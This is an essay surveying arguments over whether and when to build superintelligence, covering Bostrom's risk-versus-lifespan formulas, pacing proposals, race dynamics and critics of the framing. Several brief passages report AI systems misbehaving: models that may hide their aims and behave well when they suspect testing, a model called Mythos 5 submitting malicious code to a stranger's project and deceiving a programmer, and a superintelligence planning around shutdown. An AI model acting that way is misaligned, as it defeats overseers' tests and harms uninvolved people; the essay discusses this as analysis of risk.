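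He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, mostly from accidents and violence, and the average person would live another 1 / 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises the average number of years left if:

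(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Rearranging gives the break-even risk:

*x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97

By a formula from a man famous for warning about extinction, developing superintelligence could be worth a 97% chance of extinction. If the remaining 3% is a chance of living 1,400 years, people would live 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they have left now.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics. In the simple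 formula, that means raising 40/1,400 to the power 0.74, which lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%.

Bostrom notes that some people might survive under a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly 100%. But a count of life-years leaves out a lot. If an AI killed half of humanity, ruled the rest forever and kept them healthy for 1,400 years, the average would be 700 years per person, and the launch would be a great success by this measure.

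### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers could delay a launch for a limited time. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, another year of safety work would cut that to 15%, and 1% of people die of other causes each year. Someone alive today has a 0.80 chance of surviving an immediate launch. If everyone waits a year, the chance rises to 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.842. If a second year of work would lower the risk only from 15% to 14.5%, waiting two years would give a chance of 0.855 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.838, which is slightly worse than waiting one.

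Bostrom turns this into a formula. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. The wait that gives people the most years on average is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these waits:

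| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under this formula, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast work is soon finished, while very slow work barely reduces the risk, and people die during the wait. The formula therefore doesn't support a long delay if alignment research is hopeless, unless the risk is so high that launching never makes sense.

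One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the case for haste. He assumes that 1/40 of people, or 2.5%, die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year). The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time, so fewer people would die during a short delay now than the 1/40 rate implies. Using 0.75% leaves Bostrom's reasoning intact but lengthens the best wait in the 20% and 10% case from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they got older.

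The formula also treats superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. Bostrom considers the case where medicine or a less powerful AI provides a treatment for ageing first. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90%, they could spend 50 years making superintelligence safe, and fewer of them would die in that time than now die in 10 years. Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

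### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before putting it to full use.

He thinks a pause is worth most at that point because researchers could study the system itself, rather than only its predecessors and theories about it. Once they have it, he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years and very little after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or a few years. In some, it's worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

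He also advises developers to test the system repeatedly rather than fix the length of the pause in advance. They should launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it fails. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The tests are a weak point in Bostrom's model. It assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so a few tests are enough to expose it. But a system that hid its aims might pass every one. Irving says that the ability to hide thoughts is increasingly common in the latest AI models, and AISI couldn't rule out that newer Claude models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, the burst of safety progress could be an illusion.

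The plan also depends on someone being able to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest. A company that has just built the best AI researcher in the world will want to use it for research immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that the front-runner's lead is "measured in a small number of months". A company can pause for a few months on its own, but a pause of a few years would require an agreement with its rivals.

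### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom's paper dismayed Olle Häggström, who considers Bostrom one of the main influences on his own thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom became well known partly for arguing that the enormous number of people who might live in the future matter too. Counting them changes the calculation completely. If humanity could last a million years, a year's delay uses up a millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

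Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only one side of the question and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability, because Bostrom can say that he only did the calculation and recommended nothing. The complaint is reasonable, because Bostrom writes that the analysis implies no particular policy but then offers his slogan about harbors as a practical upshot.

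Häggström also objects that people want more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95% or 20% or even 1%, but would ask what you had been smoking. (Bostrom's simplest timing model does recommend an immediate launch at 95%, but only if further safety work would achieve almost nothing.)

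People who refuse even a 1% risk probably do so because a failed launch would kill their children along with everyone and everything else they care about, whereas a failed operation kills one patient. If they cared only about how long they lived, refusing would mean that they valued 1,400 years only about 1% more than 40, which is hard to believe. Bostrom replies that a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers, and he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. His reply covers concern for relatives who are alive now, but some people also want there to be people in 500 years.

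Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks goes a bit far, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom comes closest to an answer when he discusses who loses from delay. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from a launch and the least time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. This bears on consent because a healthy majority could vote for a thirty-year wait that people with two years to live would not survive.

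Either choice imposes something on people who didn't agree to it, but the comparison with surgery favours Häggström on this point. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably add decades to his life, and a dying patient who wants surgery can have it without imposing the risk on anyone else. OpenAI partly agrees, arguing that democracies should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single company. It has the US federal government particularly in mind, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would be taking the risk.

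### From a ban to fourteen days

Some people want to stop altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms, although Bostrom thinks they would like to see superintelligence built eventually. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous technologies, published an open letter in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. These conditions would meet Häggström's demand for consent, but if Irving is right that the disagreements won't end in time, scientific agreement may take a very long time.

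The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and points out that the letter asks for preparation to slow down, not for a slowdown now. This request fits well with the argument for urgency, because such controls take years to build and people can agree to build them while still disagreeing about when to use them.

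Governments already had some ways to delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But keeping a model from customers doesn't necessarily stop its maker from using it to build the next one, and that internal use could make takeoff fast.

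In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. He also feels the harm of delay that Bostrom describes, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as staff. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most capable models can advance.

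The limit on self-improvement would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a newly trained frontier model for its own AI research. Until a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, though that period could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

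In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "even an extra year or two". The waiting period would gain much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

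Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and proposing to slow to 50, when the sensible thing is to stop the car. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 50 had been too generous and changed the figure to 85.

Whether a short wait is useful depends on what people can find out during it. Fourteen days is enough to run a standard set of tests, but Anthropic needed about two months to discover that it had misunderstood its own models' break-ins in July. A 90-day wait could have caught that mistake. The 14-day wait does very little to slow development and is better understood as a trial of the procedure, which is how Amodei presents it. It also gives other companies something to copy.

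Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposed laws but thinks Amodei's essay assumes the main thing it needs to show. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but Amodei gives no argument that it will be enough for a superintelligence. If it isn't, a few extra months of it won't help much. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would convince it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

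### If one company stops, will the others?

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Companies make a similar argument about their competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, and that none can risk doing so alone. Each would prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slowed alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

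This can be a sound reason not to stop alone. Suppose a careful company has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and its careless rival has a 25% chance. If the careful company drops out and the rival carries on, the risk goes up by ten points. Now suppose that stopping might persuade the rival to stop too, and that a joint pause would bring the eventual risk down to 10%. If the chance of persuading the rival is *s*, stopping leads to a risk of:

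10% × *s* + 25% × (1 − *s*)

That is below 15% if *s* is more than two thirds. So the careful company should keep going if it has little influence over its rival. But by the same numbers, both companies are safer with an agreement than without one, so a company that really believes the argument from rivalry should be working hard to get one.

The argument also assumes that it matters a great deal who wins. If the careful company's risk were 24%, beating the rival would gain almost nothing, and *s* would need to be only about 7%. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, so it makes no difference to them who gets there first. Amodei thinks the winner matters a lot, because careful developers can make the risk very small. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about whether developers can align a superintelligence.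 The race may also make both companies more dangerous by leaving each less time for safety, and Amodei admits that being in front speeds up the whole field.

A company with a lead can slow down without waiting for anyone. Bostrom finds this the most attractive kind of pause because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small example, though Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Spending some of the delay on security makes sense because a lead is worthless if somebody steals the model.

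Governments would have to impose any longer pause, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If the military is exempt, the work may move there, out of public view. A national ban could push development into countries that care less about safety, and a global one would need a powerful enforcement apparatus, which might outlast its purpose. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, so we can't conclude from his list that a pause would do more harm than good.

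China is the rival that American companies mention most. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Trying to keep China behind gives it less reason to cooperate, but the restrictions also give the United States more room to slow down on its own. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the American lead is big enough to allow for reasonable precautions. The two governments have started to talk, and in September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is far short of a joint pause. Bostrom thinks that even if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

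## Critics who reject the way the question is posed

People who argue about pausing AI mostly agree that superintelligence is the thing to worry about, but other critics object to the question itself. They say that asking whether a superintelligence would be friendly assumes it will arrive, focuses attention on a machine instead of a society, or suits the companies that build AI.

### Why not just refuse to build it?

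Sparrow thinks even a kind superintelligence would be humanity's master. He thought people who fear AI should want the world to ban work on it, as it bans chemical and biological weapons, and he expected them to say so. Most people would likewise tell a chemist not to make a compound that she said might kill everyone, rather than help her make it less poisonous. Yet in 2023 he found most people who fear AI asking how to make it friendly. Many seemed to believe that anything that can be invented will be invented, so trying to stop it was pointless. Sparrow replied that they should then also worry about genetically modified superintelligent tapirs, which look no more impossible than superintelligent AI.

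In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, make a similar complaint. They argue that a guess that superintelligence might come gets treated as a given that every other policy has to fit around. They think it should be treated as one possible result of policy, which people can promote or avoid, so that the public can discuss whether it wants a superintelligence and not only how to align one.

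This was a fair description of much of the field when Sparrow submitted his paper in 2022, but it was out of date by the time the paper appeared. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. (Müller and Spielkamp cite it as an example of believing that technology can't be stopped, which is odd, since it calls for stopping AI development.) Others, including Soares, the Future of Life Institute and Irving, have since called for a ban or a pause. People can also worry more about superintelligent AI than about superintelligent tapirs without believing that every possible invention will happen, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligent AI and nobody is trying to breed superintelligent tapirs.

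The psychologist Steven Pinker also thought people should refuse to build a superintelligence, but he meant this as a reason not to worry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote his advice for dealing with an all-powerful malevolent computer: "don't build one." They agree that people will have chances to stop, but think those chances are much better before a superintelligence exists, because it could plan around later attempts, such as switching it off. Pinker's advice protects people only if everyone follows it. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to go ahead too, so believing that someone will build a superintelligence can make it more likely that someone does.

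The question of friendliness would still matter if superintelligence were banned. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. If a ban on superintelligence failed in the same way, it would be useful to know how to make the technology safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would also last only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe, and they can't agree on that unless somebody has studied it. Sparrow is right that people should ask whether to build a superintelligence before they ask how to make it friendly, but anyone who isn't sure of preventing its construction has to work on both questions.

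### The machine or the society around it

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which changed the world slowly. A new method such as the language model has little effect on the economy until companies turn it into products, customers buy them, and workplaces reorganise to use them well. Each step can only happen so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades. They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and rejected a fast takeoff. They also thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that such policies would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, a rule that let only a few licensed companies build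 powerful AI might protect people from a rogue machine, but it would also make those companies richer and harder to challenge.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their position somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". Their biggest concession is about AI that automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no need to consider a world with a fast takeoff. Now they take the possibility of self-improvement seriously enough to want regular tests for it, though they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

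Kapoor and colleagues still think that the slowest steps set the pace of progress. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test on patients. If AI reduced the discovery time to nothing, patients would still wait eight years. Kapoor and colleagues think that many heads of AI companies ignore such delays because they expect a superintelligence to remove them, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same but dread it. Other people treat the delays as fixed and want technology to fit around existing rules and professions. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing more in computer simulations.

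They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as proofs, and open-ended ones, such as deciding what to research. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Claude Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments seems at odds with this result, but somebody else had chosen the problems it worked on, and finding a question worth answering may be harder than choosing experiments.

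Their most useful argument is for resilience, a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is resilient against a hostile AI, a criminal gang and a botched software update. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and aligning one company's model doesn't stop someone from using another. This would be a good reason to invest in resilience even if researchers solved alignment.

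But slow institutions delay only the things that need their permission. Clinical trials hold back a new medicine but not a new pathogen. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, it didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it as a product. An AI trying to take power would still need chips, electricity and eventually machines, so it couldn't do everything at once, but the example of medicine is little guide to how long it would take. Slow institutions also delay resilience. A hospital that needs five years to adopt an AI system may need just as long to replace its insecure software. If capabilities keep improving quickly while institutions change slowly, the period in which AI can do more damage than people can absorb gets longer.

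The charge that superintelligence is incoherent also has some force. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) documents a long dispute among researchers over whether intelligence is a single quantity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person.) A single scale looks even less plausible now that models can prove famous theorems but misread simple pictures. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single scale. A decathlete who beat the specialists in all ten events would be the better athlete however the events were weighted. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires even less, since it concerns only AIs that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power.

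In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence a scandal. But I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and where an idea came from doesn't show whether it's true.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more specific complaint. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the conditions AI depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and politics. The papers usually treated AI as an isolated agent whose abilities keep rising. This is a serious gap in the academic literature, but the review's search took place in September 2024 and left out the reports and blogs where much of the debate happens. Some forecasters writing there now pay close attention to computing power, stolen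 models and rivalry with China.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

AI already hurts people. Police have arrested the wrong people after relying on faulty facial recognition, and schoolchildren have used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. In Scientific American in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of publishing research that misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". They expanded their attack on the industry in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*.

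The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that the companies' language of "safety" also helps them escape accountability. They say that the effort to build AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and they trace it to a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and through these to the eugenics movement of the last century. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label for this bundle is informative. It is somewhat informative about the culture of some AI companies, but as an argument about danger it has the same weakness as Farrell and Shalizi's point about science fiction.

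Gebru and Torres are more persuasive when they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has one task, so engineers can list the ways it might fail and test for each. They can't do that for a system meant to do everything. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. He also opposes the attempt to build an all-purpose machine, though for very different reasons from Gebru's.

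Saying that an AI "went rogue" can also hide what people did. AISI's staff made choices that contributed to the July 2026 incident, and so did Anthropic when it trained the model. Saying only that the AI attacked a stranger leaves out everyone who could be held responsible. But the most worrying part is that the AI carried out an attack nobody at AISI or Anthropic chose, so a full account has to include the AI's behavior as well as the human decisions.

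Researchers can test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

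The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly in the first experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than their title makes.

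Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. However, people can rate two dangers as serious without giving up anything, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the results leave open whether warnings change what institutions fund and regulate.

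Evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs while extinction was much in the news. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophes. They also say that groups working on AI ethics continued to get funding. (One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.) These examples show that lawmakers didn't forget present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Müller and Spielkamp reply by citing $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has given to AI safety research. That funding is a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms, and a donor who fears extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics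 instead.

Some measures help with both present harms and those feared from a superintelligence. An article in TIME notes that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch an AI evading human control. The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate. When Mythos 5 deceived a real programmer in July 2026, it did a small version of what people fear from a superintelligence. Other harms don't overlap much. For example, research on whether a superintelligence would accept shutdown won't help someone whom biased software has turned down for a flat.

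*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* offers a different reason to put other risks ahead of extinction by a rogue AI. It argues that a "rogue human" using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier, so that danger is more urgent. It may well come earlier, but people don't always have to start on the earliest danger first. If the river may flood in spring and a flood wall takes all winter to build, you have to start on the wall now, even if your roof is already leaking.

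Unlike the harm AI does now, a future catastrophe is uncertain. But Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Even the 0.12% that the typical sceptic gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study is 12,000 times as high. Müller and Spielkamp distrust such figures because they are experts' opinions rather than measured frequencies. They are right that the figures are opinions, but anyone who calls the danger imaginary is also giving an opinion, with much more confidence.

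### Who gains from the alarm

AI companies that warn that their technology is dangerously powerful may also be advertising it. The journal Nature made this charge in a 2023 editorial that Price criticises. It said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Müller and Spielkamp explain why extinction is a convenient danger for a company to talk about. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if humanity dies out, the lost profits won't matter to anyone, whereas a law against biased hiring software would reduce profits this year.

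Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the boom in investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and frightened people. They add that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, makes almost the opposite accusation to Nature's, that the companies want regulation. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's November plan for new laws "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry controls the rules and uses them to protect itself, often against smaller competitors. Suppose testing and audits would add $50 million a year to a company's expenses. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. This is a real problem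 with such laws, even if their proponents are sincere. Legislators can reduce it by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, as Amodei suggests, though a newcomer trying to catch up would still have to pay.

Both charges could be true, since a company might welcome rules that hamper its rivals and resist rules about bias. But if asking for regulation and resisting it both count as proof of selfishness, nothing a company did could count as evidence that it wasn't selfish.

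Warnings about AI can also expose companies to lawsuits. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The companies would help the plaintiffs by standing behind those statements, but would confirm the charge of hype if they called them exaggerated. They might argue instead that the danger comes from careless developers and that they are careful. The suit makes future warnings riskier as advertising, but it doesn't prove that past ones were sincere, because the executives may not have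 expected anyone to use them in court.

A speaker's interests affect how much you should trust them, and a simple formula shows how. Let *D* be the claim that the danger is real and *W* the fact that somebody warned of it:

odds of *D* after the warning = odds of *D* before × *P*(*W* | *D*) / *P*(*W* | not *D*)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a chief executive had an 80% chance of issuing a warning whether or not the danger was real, the fraction is 1 and your estimate stays at 10%. Now suppose a researcher would have a 30% chance of giving up a well-paid job in protest if the danger were real, and a 5% chance if it weren't. The fraction is 6, the odds become 6 to 9, and your estimate rises to 40%. (For a real resignation the fraction is probably smaller, because a company with thousands of employees usually has someone who would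 resign over almost anything.)

The selfish executive's warning in this example is worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Someone who learns that a speaker would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real should return to their earlier estimate of the danger, and would need evidence about AI, not about the speaker, to go lower.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has some kind of stake in it. Sparrow points out that MIRI has received money from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, and that the Future of Life Institute has received money from Elon Musk. Butterick (2026), who in *Big AI to humanity* dismisses scenarios in which AIs escape and design a supervirus as "primarily a vessel for fear", is a lawyer in eight copyright cases against AI companies. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay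 is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. These are reasons to check people's claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the boosters fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and their own managers then overruled them. The shuttle exploded after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Boisjoly had data about the seals that NASA could have judged without considering his motives. AISI's tests of how present models behave can be judged the same way. Claims about a superintelligence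 are harder to judge like this, because there isn't one to test.
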